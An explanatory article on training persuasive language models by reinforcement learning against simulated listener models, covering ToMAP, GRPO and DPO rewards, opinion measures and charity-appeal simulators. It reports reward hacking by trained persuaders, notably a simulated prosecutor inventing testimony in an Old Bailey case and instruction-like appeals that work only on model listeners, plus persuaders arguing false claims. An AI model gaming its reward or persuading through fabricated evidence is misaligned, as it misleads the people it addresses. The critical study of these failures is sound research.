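# Training persuasive language models on simulated audiences

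## The basic idea of training a persuader on simulated listeners

Researchers can further train a language model to persuade by having it argue with other language models that play listeners. They ask the listeners for their opinions before and after the argument and reward the model for the change. No person has to take part, but it is still unclear how much a model can learn about persuading people this way.

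*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) includes a shortened conversation about the claim that a minimum wage of 15 dollars an hour will raise unemployment and hurt small businesses. One model argued for the claim, starting with the burden on firms in labour-intensive trades such as retail and hospitality, which might have to cut jobs to survive. The listener, a second model that initially opposed the claim, called this a valid concern but answered that moderate increases had not consistently led to job losses, since firms adapt with small price rises or lower staff turnover. After two more exchanges, the listener conceded that an abrupt rise "could lead to undesired results".

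The listener's agreement with the claim rose by 0.375 on a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). Han and colleagues report only the change, but a listener that began at 0.25, a typical start for this model, would have ended at 0.625. This conversation comes from a test of the finished model. Training uses conversations of the same form, and the reward for each message is the change in agreement that follows it, with some rescaling.

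The persuader is the model being trained, and the simulated persuadee is the model it is trained to persuade. The persuadee's persona is the description it is given of its traits, background and starting opinion. Personas vary in detail. Han and colleagues told their persuadee little more than that it was Bob, "a sensible AI agent", while Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, wrote a psychological profile for each persuadee, which the persuader is not shown and must infer from the conversation.

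Opinion shift is the listener's agreement after the conversation minus its agreement before, with movement toward the persuader's position counted as positive and movement away as negative. When the minimum-wage persuader argued the same claim to two other models, one did not change its opinion and the other ended 0.25 further from the persuader's position.

Many uses of a persuasive model are unobjectionable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) mentions price negotiation, appeals for charity and help with wellness programmes, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) adds messages that promote vaccination. The same skill would also help someone spread falsehoods or exploit people's insecurities, and training a model to have it takes little computing power. The persuader that Han and colleagues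 trained has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and the whole set-up ran on five graphics cards.

### How the reward changes the persuader

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces several outputs, each output receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The process then repeats with the adjusted model.

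Liu and colleagues, for instance, have the persuader hold four separate conversations for each scenario. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is the opinion shift, and that the four conversations score 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.2. Training makes the wording of the 0.4 conversation a little more probable and the wording of the two 0.1 conversations a little less probable. The 0.2 conversation has no effect because its score equals the average. Nobody has to write a model argument or explain why the best attempt worked. Training makes whatever raised the score more likely, whether that was a sharp reply to an objection or an invented statistic.

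The persuadee doesn't learn during training. Cheng and You keep its weights fixed and treat it as part of the persuader's environment, and Liu and colleagues also freeze theirs. Human listeners might catch on to a trick they kept hearing, but a frozen model with no memory of earlier conversations can't. Any weakness it has therefore remains for the whole run, and each conversation that happens to exploit it makes the persuader more likely to do so again.

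### Why the listeners are not people

Training with paid human listeners instead would be difficult, first because of the number of conversations needed. Han and colleagues report 200 training steps with a batch of 128, or about 25,600 conversations. At roughly 400 seconds a step, the run takes about 22 hours. If a person needed ten minutes for each conversation, the listeners would spend more than 4,200 hours on them. Liu and colleagues' run comes to some 14,400 conversations, with two passes through 1,800 scenarios and four attempts at each scenario per pass. By comparison, Cheng and You recruited 45 participants to judge whether the simulated listener's reactions looked reasonable in 149 transcripts. They call human evaluation subjective as well as expensive.

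More money would not solve every problem with using human listeners. Comparing four attempts on the same scenario only makes sense if the listener starts each one in the same state of mind, and people can't forget the previous conversation on request. A researcher can restart a simulated persuadee as often as needed and choose its starting state. Wei and colleagues, for example, start their simulated jurors at a probability of conviction of either 0.5 (neutral) or 0.1 (stubborn).

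Consent is another problem with training a persuader on real people. In an ordinary persuasion experiment, the researchers have the messages in advance, so an ethics board can review them and participants can learn roughly what to expect. A persuader in training searches for whatever works, and nobody can predict what it will find. Some of the people it practised on would be left with opinions that a half-trained system had given them by bad means. Han and colleagues argue that people should know when an AI is trying to persuade them and be able to opt out. They also advise against experiments that hide the AI's identity, because the resulting change of opinion could be irreversible. Simulated listeners avoid the consent problem during training, but it returns when researchers test the finished persuader on people.

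### A stand-in for human opinion

Training raises the simulated shift. For most of the uses above, what matters is the human shift, and the simulated one merely stands in for it. (There are exceptions. Han and colleagues point out that models now work in customer service and in the review of academic papers, so persuading a model can be a practical end in itself.)

A simulated listener is a good stand-in to the extent that it reacts as people do. It may be too credulous, meaning that a message shifts its views more than the same message would shift people's. Only an experiment that includes people can establish this. A likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, whatever the merits. Sycophancy may explain some of the credulity but not necessarily all of it, since a listener that can't check a false claim might believe it without being agreeable.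 Simulated listeners can also be too hard to persuade. Liu and colleagues complain that those in earlier frameworks tend to be "unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily obstinate", depending on the underlying model.

Training reinforces whatever raises the persuader's score, so an imprecise stand-in can do more harm than it would if the persuader's attempts were random. Where the simulated shift differs from the human shift, training can increase the simulated shift without increasing the human one. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to measure.

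### From choosing reviews to writing arguments

Researchers faced this problem before they had language models to play the listeners. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated travel agent for a ten-round game. In each round, the agent sees seven reviews of a hotel with their scores and sends the customer one review without its score. The customer then accepts or declines the hotel. The agent earns a point for every acceptance. A customer who accepts earns one of the seven scores, drawn at random, minus 8, and so loses points by accepting bad hotels. The agent chose reviews by searching through possible continuations of the game, using a model of human customers trained on 408 recorded games. That model predicted real customers' decisions with 82.4% accuracy.

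The researchers found testing on people too expensive at scale, so they ran most of their tests on simulated customers. Across six types of simulated customer, the agent sold an average of 7.02 hotels out of ten, against 6.89 for a crude rule that always sends the highest-scoring review. In tests on real people, 100 for each method, the agent sold an average of 7.44 hotels and the rule 8.03.

The lead in simulation was small, so the reversal should not be given too much weight. It came from the people who accepted nine or ten hotels, who numbered 50 of 100 under the crude rule and 30 with the agent. Among everyone else, the two methods were nearly level (6.60 and 6.51). The simulations had missed how readily some people would accept almost everything. People were the easier audience in this game, so simulated listeners are not always easier to persuade.

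Across the automated experts that Raifer and colleagues compared in simulation, the expert's earnings and the customer's earnings had a correlation of −0.76, so the more an expert earned, the less its customers tended to earn. Every review was genuine, and the experts influenced customers just by choosing which one to show.

In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how customers in a version of the same game would respond to an expert unlike those in the training data. Training a persuader raises the same difficulty, since each update makes it slightly different from the speaker that earlier listeners heard. They collected 87,000 decisions from 245 people who played against automated experts in a phone game, then added games with simulated decision makers. The simulated players followed a mixture of rules of thumb,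 based on past rounds and the content of the review, and got better with experience as people do. Adding them improved prediction accuracy by 7.1% on the hardest 15% of cases. But these players could only accept or decline a hotel, and Shapira and colleagues used them to train a predictor of human choices, not a persuader.

Reinforcement learning of general persuaders, which write their own arguments on any topic to a listener that can answer back, arrived in 2025 with the work of Han and colleagues and of Cheng and You. The latter start from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how an informed "sender" (here the persuader) can influence a rational "receiver" (here the persuadee) by choosing what to reveal. One condition in that theory gives a sense of how odd a large average shift is. If $\mu_0$ is the receiver's belief before the message and $\mu$ the belief after it, then

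$$\mathbb{E}[\mu] = \mu_0$$

where the average runs over all the messages the sender might have sent, each weighted by how probable it is. A rational receiver knows that the sender is partial and discounts accordingly, so good news in some cases has to balance bad news in others. The sender can still profit, because a modest change of belief may tip the receiver into a different action. What the sender can't do is push belief up on average. Yet a reward for opinion shift asks for just that. Some of the shift that persuaders achieve may be honest learning, where the listener's starting opinion was badly informed. The rest has to come from listeners who fall short of the theory's rational receiver, as people do and as language models may do in ways of their own.

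### Two failures with different remedies

Reward hacking in this setting can mean that the persuader learns tactics that work only on the simulator, or that it learns dishonest tactics that also work on people.

Wei and colleagues quote a sentence from one of their trained persuaders that may work only on simulated listeners: "I urge you to update your belief." Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model that is about to report its belief as a number might comply. A human juror would more likely find the remark strange. It is only a guess that this explains why such language spread during training, since the juror in those experiments was itself a language model.

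Wei and colleagues give an example of a dishonest tactic. They train persuaders to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey, including the trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in January 1804. According to the evidence, rumours of a ghost had alarmed Hammersmith for about five weeks, and a relative had warned Millwood about his white clothing. The prosecutor's opening argument raised the juror's estimated probability of conviction only from 0.1 to 0.12. In its next argument, the prosecutor asserted, without any support in the evidence, that no one had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing. A person who took the prosecutor's word would be misled in the same way as a language model.

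Wei and colleagues treat the invented testimony as reward hacking, which it is if the developer wanted honest persuasion, but the training worked as intended if the developer wanted influence by any means.

A trial on human listeners would expose tactics that work only on simulated ones, because the shift in opinion would shrink or vanish. The same trial would score an effective liar highly unless someone also checked what it had said. A more lifelike simulated audience should make simulator-only tactics less effective, but it offers no protection against lies that people believe, and it could even train a more capable liar by rewarding the most convincing lies. Training on real listeners would not solve this problem either. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became more deceptive when developers trained them on human feedback. To discourage dishonesty, the reward has to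 take account of how the persuader changed the listener's mind, as well as how far the listener's opinion shifted.

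## How a simulated persuadee is built and its opinion measured

To build a simulated persuadee, a researcher chooses a language model, describes the listener it should play, sets or measures a starting opinion, and has the model reply to the persuader's messages. The researcher then asks for its opinion in a separate question. Each of these choices can change how far that opinion appears to move.

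### Choosing the model and the persona

Han and colleagues trained their persuader against Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and also tested persuaders on LLaMa 3.1 and Phi-4. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, shifted Qwen's agreement by 8 to 13 points out of 100, depending on the set of claims. On the same claims, it shifted LLaMa 3.1's agreement by less than 4 points and Phi-4's by 22 to 27. A 20-point shift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was used as the simulated listener.

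When the simulated listener changes, the ranking of persuaders is steadier than the size of the opinion shift. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. In two of the tests they also replaced the listener, GPT-4.1-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. However, these persuaders were off-the-shelf models, and one trained against a particular listener may have adapted to it.

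The persona usually goes into the model's instructions. Han and colleagues' persona, Bob, has no age, job or politics. Researchers who study charity appeals can draw on more detail from PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 online conversations in which one paid participant tried to persuade another to give to Save the Children. It includes the listeners' demographic details and personality scores. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, had GPT-4o turn entries such as "extrovert, 2.33" into a prose description of each person. They then fine-tuned their persuadee, training it further on the conversations to reply as the real listeners had. This ties the replies to human behaviour more closely than a prompt can, though only for one charity and sums of up to two dollars.

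It is hard to say how much the persona matters. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, fifteen models tried to persuade each of two simulated personas to eat less meat. The models' rankings on the two personas correlated at −0.30. This gives reason to doubt results from a single persona, but it doesn't show that what works on one persona fails on the other, because with only fifteen models, unrelated rankings could easily produce that correlation by chance.

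### Setting or asking for the starting opinion

Researchers can dictate the persuadee's starting opinion, as Wei and colleagues do with their neutral and stubborn jurors. Every persuader then has the same room to shift that opinion. But a persuadee that opposes a claim only because it was told to may lack the reasons a person would have for opposing it.

Opinion can also be measured by asking the persuadee to state it. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), the persuadee speaks first and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). On matters of opinion, the average first rating was close to neutral for most models, but individual ratings clustered at 2 and 4. The study reuses the same opening message and rating for every persuader, so they all face the same persuadee.

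They also asked each of five models for its opinion five more times. Four models hardly varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.12 points or less, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.49. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that the other four hold consistent opinions. Yet even for the steadiest model, the most common repeated answer matched the rating recorded in the experiment in only 75% of cases, and for Llama-3.1-8B it matched in 16%. Since the repeated answers agree so closely, the mismatch probably comes from a difference in how the question was asked. It matters because a persuadee whose recorded rating is unusually low may later return to its usual answer, which would look like persuasion.

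It isn't always clear which method a study used. Han and colleagues write that their prompt makes the persuadee disagree at first, and the average starting scores are low, between 18 and 33 out of 100. But the printed prompt tells the persuadee, Bob, only to be "sensible in either opposing or supporting the claim", which favours neither side. The low scores may come from the choice of claims, or from an instruction the paper doesn't print.

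### The reply and the question that follows it

In Han and colleagues' set-up, the persuadee reads the conversation so far, writes a thought that the persuader doesn't see, and then replies in at most 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its instructions are to respond to the other side's arguments, point out fallacies and avoid repeating itself. This makes it a more diligent debating partner than many people, who would lose interest or change the subject.

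A separate prompt then shows the persuadee the conversation and asks for its attitude to the claim, with five options from "Disagree" to "Agree". The answer doesn't become part of the conversation. Bozdag and colleagues' persuadee instead attaches a rating to each message and can see its earlier ratings, which might make it less likely to change its rating.

However the researcher asks, the persuadee may rate something other than the claim. In an example from Bozdag and colleagues, a persuader argued that eating watermelon seeds makes watermelons grow in your stomach. Llama-3.3-70B ended by reporting complete support, the highest possible rating, without accepting that the claim was true. It explained that the statement could be "a useful educational tool" if presented as a humorous exaggeration and followed by the facts.

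Average agreement with false claims fell at the final question, which reminded the persuadee of the original claim. Bozdag and colleagues think the persuadee had sometimes won the persuader over and then reported agreement with arguments that no longer supported the claim. The reminder evidently helps, but it doesn't always work, since the watermelon rating was given after it.

### Four ways to read an opinion

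Researchers also use the five-point scale with people, which puts simulated and human shifts in the same units. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which 391 participants rated their agreement with statements on such a scale before and after reading three messages on each topic. However, the scale is coarse, so a persuadee that is close to changing its answer and one that is far from changing it can both choose "Neutral".

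A stated number can record smaller changes in opinion than a five-point scale. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses agreement from 0 to 100 as one of its measures, while Wei and colleagues use the juror's probability of conviction. In the Hammersmith ghost case, that probability moved from 0.1 to 0.12, a change that a five-point scale would almost certainly miss. But a difference that small may be only a change in the model's wording rather than in its opinion.

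Researchers can also look at the probabilities behind the answer. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) measures a model's confidence about factual questions from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and PROBE-RPO, a method for training persuaders, also reads beliefs from token probabilities. For personas, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) computes the probability of each permitted answer and averages the answers' numerical values, weighted by those probabilities.

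Suppose the answers run from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1) in steps of 0.25, and their probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The belief score is

$$0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.40$$

If an argument shifts 0.05 of the probability from "disagree" to "agree", the score rises to 0.425. The most likely answer is still "disagree", so a measure based on that answer alone would show no change.

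A drawback of this sensitivity is that the probability of writing "yes" depends on how the question is worded as well as on what the model would defend in an argument. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* tries to reduce the problem by asking five differently worded questions about each belief. People also have no token probabilities, so a shift measured this way has no direct human counterpart.

The fourth option is to look at what the persuadee does. Wang and colleagues use a text-matching rule to find the donation in the persuadee's last message, then divide it by the two-dollar maximum. For a charity, a donation is closer to the real goal than a rating is. But a simulated persuadee has no money, so it gives up nothing by promising a donation. A donation also reveals little about opinion, since people may give to be polite or to end the conversation.

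Even closely related measures can disagree. Bozdag and colleagues gave persuadees a multiple-choice question after their conversations, with options that restated the five ratings as full sentences. On matters of opinion, their choice was on the same side as their rating in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. For false factual claims, the range was from 69% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 98%.

Dementaviciute and colleagues found larger disagreements between whole tests. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the rankings of persuaders had an average correlation of only 0.25. Tests that shared a scoring method agreed no better than tests that didn't, which suggests that the task matters more than the scoring method. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the tests differ in both respects at once.

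### Asking about the claim and its opposite

Language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite. Han and colleagues therefore have the persuadee rate both, each from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). If $s'(Q)$ is its rating of the claim and $s'(\neg Q)$ its rating of the negation, the balanced score is

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s'(Q) - s'(\neg Q)}{8}$$

The score always lies between 0 and 1. A persuadee that partly disagrees with the claim (1) and partly agrees with its negation (3) has a score of 0.5 + (1 − 3)/8 = 0.25. If it is neutral about both after the conversation (2 and 2), its score rises to 0.50, an opinion shift of 0.25. A one-step change in either rating changes the score by 0.125, so the rise of 0.375 in the minimum-wage conversation was three steps.

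A persuadee that agrees with every statement would give two ratings of 4 and also score 0.50. The balanced score therefore corrects for a general tendency to agree, but not for a tendency to side with the persuader, which is the more worrying form of sycophancy here. A persuadee that adopts the persuader's position to be agreeable will raise its rating of the claim and lower its rating of the negation, and both changes count as persuasion. A persuadee with contradictory opinions also gets the same score as one with no opinion.

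### What the human checks establish

Han and colleagues checked whether the persuadee's reported opinions fit what it had said. Human experts inferred the persuadee's attitude from the dialogue alone in 100 conversations, 20 for each of the five possible final ratings. They chose the same rating as the persuadee 78% of the time.

With five equally common ratings, guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the readers achieved:

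$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.725$$

Bozdag and colleagues ran a similar check with 12 graduate students and 125 conversations. The students judged whether the persuadee agreed, disagreed or was neutral, and their judgements matched the persuadee's own ratings 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63.

These results are good, but they show only that the persuadee's words match its score. The experts were judging Bob's opinion, not giving their own, and a reader can tell that Bob will report agreement if he writes that Alice has convinced him. Han and colleagues present the check as support for using language models as persuadees, but even a persuadee that was far too easily convinced could pass it perfectly, as long as it sounded convinced whenever its rating went up.

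Few researchers compare the simulated persuadee's changes of opinion with those of real people. According to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), even systems that explicitly model the listener's mental state are typically tested only in simulated dialogue.

### A simulated audience for a charity appeal

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) used the PersuasionForGood conversations to build a persuader that asks for donations. Their simulated donor is Mistral 7B, a small open model. Its prompts are based on an agenda that structures the conversation.

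Zeng and colleagues estimate the donor's personality from what it writes, rather than assuming that the model will keep to a persona given in a prompt. Such personas can drift as a conversation goes on. After each exchange, a small predictor turns the latest messages into 81 numbers that represent 32 attributes. Twenty-five attributes are numerical and take one number each, while the other seven are categorical and take eight each.

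The persuader receives this estimate along with the conversation and chooses one of 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to the charity's credibility. A retrieval system then looks for a suitable line in the original human conversations, and a language model writes one if nothing fits well enough. The persuader therefore learns which strategy to use and when, but it doesn't learn to write. Its reward for each turn is

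$$r = 0.4\,r_{\text{agree}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{donate}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{change}}$$

where the terms stand for agreement to donate, the amount donated and changes of mind. (The printed formula repeats the change-of-mind symbol where agreement belongs, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) The penalty reflects something that happened in the human conversations. Some people agreed to donate and then gave nothing, and others gave without having agreed.

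Models estimate the three terms of the reward from the text of the dialogue, and the estimates are poor. In tests, the models explained 15.5% of the variation in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement. The last figure was not reliably different from zero, so the agreement term, one of the two most heavily weighted parts of the reward, was close to noise.

Zeng and colleagues ran 240 simulated conversations for each version of the persuader. Versions that used the personality estimates generally received more reward than versions that didn't. The version with the highest donation total used both the personality estimates and the change-of-mind penalty. Versions with the penalty tended to have fewer or smaller changes of mind. All of these results are predicted rewards, and Zeng and colleagues did not test the persuader on people. They acknowledge that errors in the predictors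 may have affected what the persuader learned.

In their own sample conversation, the simulated donor slips into the fundraiser's role. When the persuader asks how much it would like to give, the donor asks whether two dollars would "feel comfortable for you today" and adds that this could pay for emergency food for five children for a month. The system still labels the reply as the donor naming an amount, so a mix-up of roles could be mistaken for a successful appeal.

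Fine-tuning on real listeners' replies, as Wang and colleagues did, might make such slips rarer. To check whether their simulator could pass for a person, they showed three annotators 50 pairs of conversations, one with a human and one with the simulator in each pair. The annotators' labels were 48% "human", 32% "simulator" and 20% "cannot identify". Wang and colleagues don't report how many labels were correct, so the annotators may have usually been able to tell the difference, or they may have been guessing.

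It is also unclear whether the annotators saw the donation persuadee. The same study trained a model for emotional support, and Wang and colleagues describe the pairs as conversations with a "supporter", their name for that model. Even if the annotators did see the donation persuadee, they judged whether the conversations seemed human. A persuadee could write exactly as people do and still promise two dollars after an appeal that most people would turn down.

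## How opinion shift becomes a training reward

Suppose a persuader sends three messages and the persuadee's agreement rises by 0.375. Making some words more likely and others less likely through training requires two pieces of information that this number doesn't provide: which message caused the increase, and whether 0.375 is a good result for that claim and that listener.

### One update in ToMAP

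ToMAP, the training method of Han and colleagues, rewards each message separately for the change in agreement that follows it.

Han and colleagues split conversations up because they found it hard to train on whole ones. Splitting makes it clear which message to reward, but no message is rewarded for what it makes possible later. If a question brings out the listener's real worry and the next message addresses that worry, the second message may get all the reward.

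They then divide the shift by the room the listener had left to move. If $S$ is the agreement before the message and $S'$ the agreement after the reply, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S'-S}{1-S} & \text{if } S' \ge S \\[2ex] \dfrac{S'-S}{S} & \text{if } S' < S \end{cases}$$

The reward measures a gain in agreement as a share of the remaining distance to full agreement, and a loss as a share of the listener's initial agreement.

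| Agreement before | Agreement after | Shift | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −1.00 |

The reward for the last step to full agreement is three times the reward for a step of the same size starting from 0.25. Han and colleagues justify this by arguing that agreement is harder to raise when it is already high.

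The formula also makes the reward for a risky argument depend on the listener's initial agreement. An argument that is equally likely to raise or lower agreement by 0.25 has an average shift of zero. With a listener who starts at 0.25, its average reward is (0.33 − 1.00)/2, or about −0.33, so training discourages it. With a listener who starts at 0.75, the average reward is about +0.33, so training encourages it. In theory, the persuader should therefore learn to avoid risky arguments with sceptics and use them with listeners who are nearly convinced, but Han and colleagues don't report whether it does.

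The full reward adds four smaller terms, each multiplied by 0.1. Two reward correct formatting, which keeps the persuader's private thought apart from its argument. The third penalises repetition when more than 10% of the eight-token sequences in a message appear in the persuader's earlier messages. The fourth penalises arguments longer than 200 tokens.

The length and repetition penalties are much smaller than the persuasion reward. Moving a listener's opinion from 0.25 by one step of 0.125 adds 0.17 to the reward, while the penalty for a 300-token argument is only 0.05. A persuader trained without ToMAP's extra modules ended up repeating up to 12% of its text from one message to the next, for which the penalty would be 0.002.

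No term checks whether the argument is true. The persuader's instructions forbid "unverified information", but it loses no reward by ignoring them.

### From the reward to new weights

Han and colleagues adjust the persuader's weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward. It then makes a message's tokens more likely if the message receives more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it receives less. PPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, since a large change based on a few conversations could ruin the model.

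The training tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(X) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(T,Q) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(X(T \mid x)\,\|\,X_{\mathrm{ref}}(T \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the persuader, $T$ its message, $Q$ the claim and $x$ everything in its prompt. $X_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the persuader as it was before training. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the persuader's word probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero if they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

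The penalty discourages the persuader from drifting into strange language that happens to raise the persuadee's rating. But Han and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.001, so a divergence of 10 would lower the reward by only 0.01. The penalty also doesn't measure honesty. An invented statistic in fluent prose may be about as likely under the reference model as a real one, so both may receive nearly the same penalty.

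### Predicting the listener's objections

ToMAP stands for "Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader". Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else thinks. ToMAP gives the persuader two kinds of information about the listener.

The first comes from the counterclaim predictor, which is a prompt rather than a separate model. It has the persuader generate reasons someone might support the opposite claim, and three of these go into the persuader's instructions for the debate. The attitude predictor, a small classifier, then uses the conversation to estimate how strongly the persuadee agrees with each counterclaim, picking one of the five possible ratings.

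In an example about the costs of having a US vice-president, the persuader learns that Bob, the persuadee, probably agrees strongly that the vice-president is needed as first in line to the presidency (7 out of 8). He is lukewarm about the vice-president's deciding vote in the Senate (4 out of 8). The persuader can then choose to attack the weaker point or address the stronger one.

Han and colleagues trained the attitude predictor on 25,300 examples from an ordinary reinforcement-learning run, in which they asked the persuadee for its actual ratings. The predictor chose the right rating 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o when simply asked to predict the rating and 20% for guessing.

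The evidence for the counterclaims is weaker. A model that compares the meaning of texts scored them as about 74% similar to counterclaims that persuadee models wrote themselves. But any two arguments on the same side of the same topic will be fairly similar, and Han and colleagues give no baseline.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on claims from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The table shows how far the model shifted the opinion of the persuadee used in training, in average points out of 100, on test claims from that forum and two other collections.

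| Version of the persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.44 |
| Untrained, with both predictors | 8.18 |
| Fine-tuned on successful conversations | 10.11 |
| Reinforcement learning, with counterclaims only | 11.86 |
| Reinforcement learning, no predictors | 14.70 |
| ToMAP, predictors switched off for the test | 14.47 |
| ToMAP | 19.19 |
| ToMAP, with the persuadee's true attitudes | 19.42 |

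The predictors did not help the untrained model, so the persuader evidently had to learn to use their information. Larger untrained models benefited slightly at most. GPT-4o's average rose from 10.17 to 11.69 with the predictors, but to 12.10 when the researchers just prompted it to think longer.

Surprisingly, counterclaims without attitudes gave a worse result than no counterclaims (11.86 against 14.70). Han and colleagues use the 11.86 to show how much the attitude predictor contributes, but don't discuss why it is lower than the result for ordinary reinforcement learning. Perhaps the persuader wasted words on objections that Bob didn't hold, or that training run was unlucky.

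The accuracy of the attitude estimates, however, hardly mattered. Asking the persuadee directly gave almost the same result as using a predictor that was wrong 40% of the time. The persuader seems to need only a rough idea of which objections the persuadee takes seriously.

A second base model, LLaMa3.2-3B, showed the same pattern. Its score rose from 10.07 to 19.03 with reinforcement learning and to 23.83 with ToMAP. These are large relative gains, but the persuadee started at about 30 points on average, so the Qwen version of ToMAP brought it only to about 49, which left the typical listener undecided.

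All of these conversations had three messages from each side, as in training. When Han and colleagues extended them to ten, ToMAP finished 11.86 points ahead of the untrained model and 10.64 points ahead of the version trained without predictors. That version's lead over the untrained model had therefore shrunk to 1.2 points, so what it had learned helped mainly in the short conversations it was trained on.

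### Comparing several attempts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without PPO's critic. Like the earlier example with four conversations, it compares each attempt, or rollout, with the average of its group, but it also divides by the standard deviation. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the reward is the opinion shift, and four rollouts produce shifts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61. Training makes the two middle rollouts less likely, even though they persuaded the listener, because their shifts were below the group's mean.

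Because of the division, only the relative differences matter. Shifts of 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.07 would give the same advantages. This helps the persuader learn from stubborn persuadees, but small random changes in their ratings can also influence training as much as real persuasion. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the persuader learns nothing from them.

Preference tuning uses an even simpler comparison, between one attempt that worked and one that failed. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had persuaders argue for false statements, such as that Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). The persuaders tried eleven psychological strategies, including flattery and appeals to authority. The researchers recorded which messages the listener believed, then used direct preference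 optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the successful message relative to the failed one.

The method needs no listener once the pairs exist, but the gains were small and uneven. When the prompt didn't specify a strategy, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 29% to 30% and Falcon-3-7B's from 68% to 70%, while Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 44% to 41%. Qwen did worse on eight of the twelve prompts (one per strategy and one without). One possible reason is that the persuader learns from a fixed set of old messages and gets no feedback on how the listener would respond to its new ones. Han and colleagues' fine-tuning on successful conversations has the same limitation, and it also achieved much less than reinforcement learning.

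### A reward based on Bayesian persuasion

Cheng and You trained persuaders with PPO and GRPO, using a reward they derived from Bayesian persuasion. In that theory, the sender commits in advance to a rule that links the facts to what the receiver will see. The receiver knows the rule and interprets the evidence accordingly.

For example, suppose that a product has a 20% chance of being good and that a customer will buy it only if the chance is at least 50%. The seller commits to a test that every good product passes, along with a quarter of the bad ones. The test passes 40% of products, and half of those are good, so the customer buys every product that passes. If only good products passed, the seller would sell just 20%, and with no test it would sell none. The customer still judges the odds correctly, since a product that passes has a 50% chance of being good.

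The version with language models keeps the two roles but drops the commitment. The sender is given a claim to argue for and can write anything within a word limit. Its prompt describes it as knowing the true state of the world, or having informative signals about it, with information as its only means of influence. But the prompt contains no evidence to reveal or withhold, so the sender can "reveal" anything, including things it has made up.

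The receiver's prompt describes the receiver as a rational agent that is "not naive or easily manipulated", but it also describes the sender as using information "objectively". In the theory, the receiver can rely on the evidence because it knows the rule that produced it. Here, nothing backs up the claim that the sender is objective, and a human reading the same argument wouldn't see that claim.

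The receiver chooses one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7), and the sender's reward is the value of the chosen position minus a baseline. Cheng and You describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion, but this value depends only on the position and not on whether the claim is true. (The printed formula sets the baseline at the best value available to the sender, which would always be 7 and would rule out positive rewards. The reported gains are changes in the receiver's score, so the intended baseline is presumably its starting position.)

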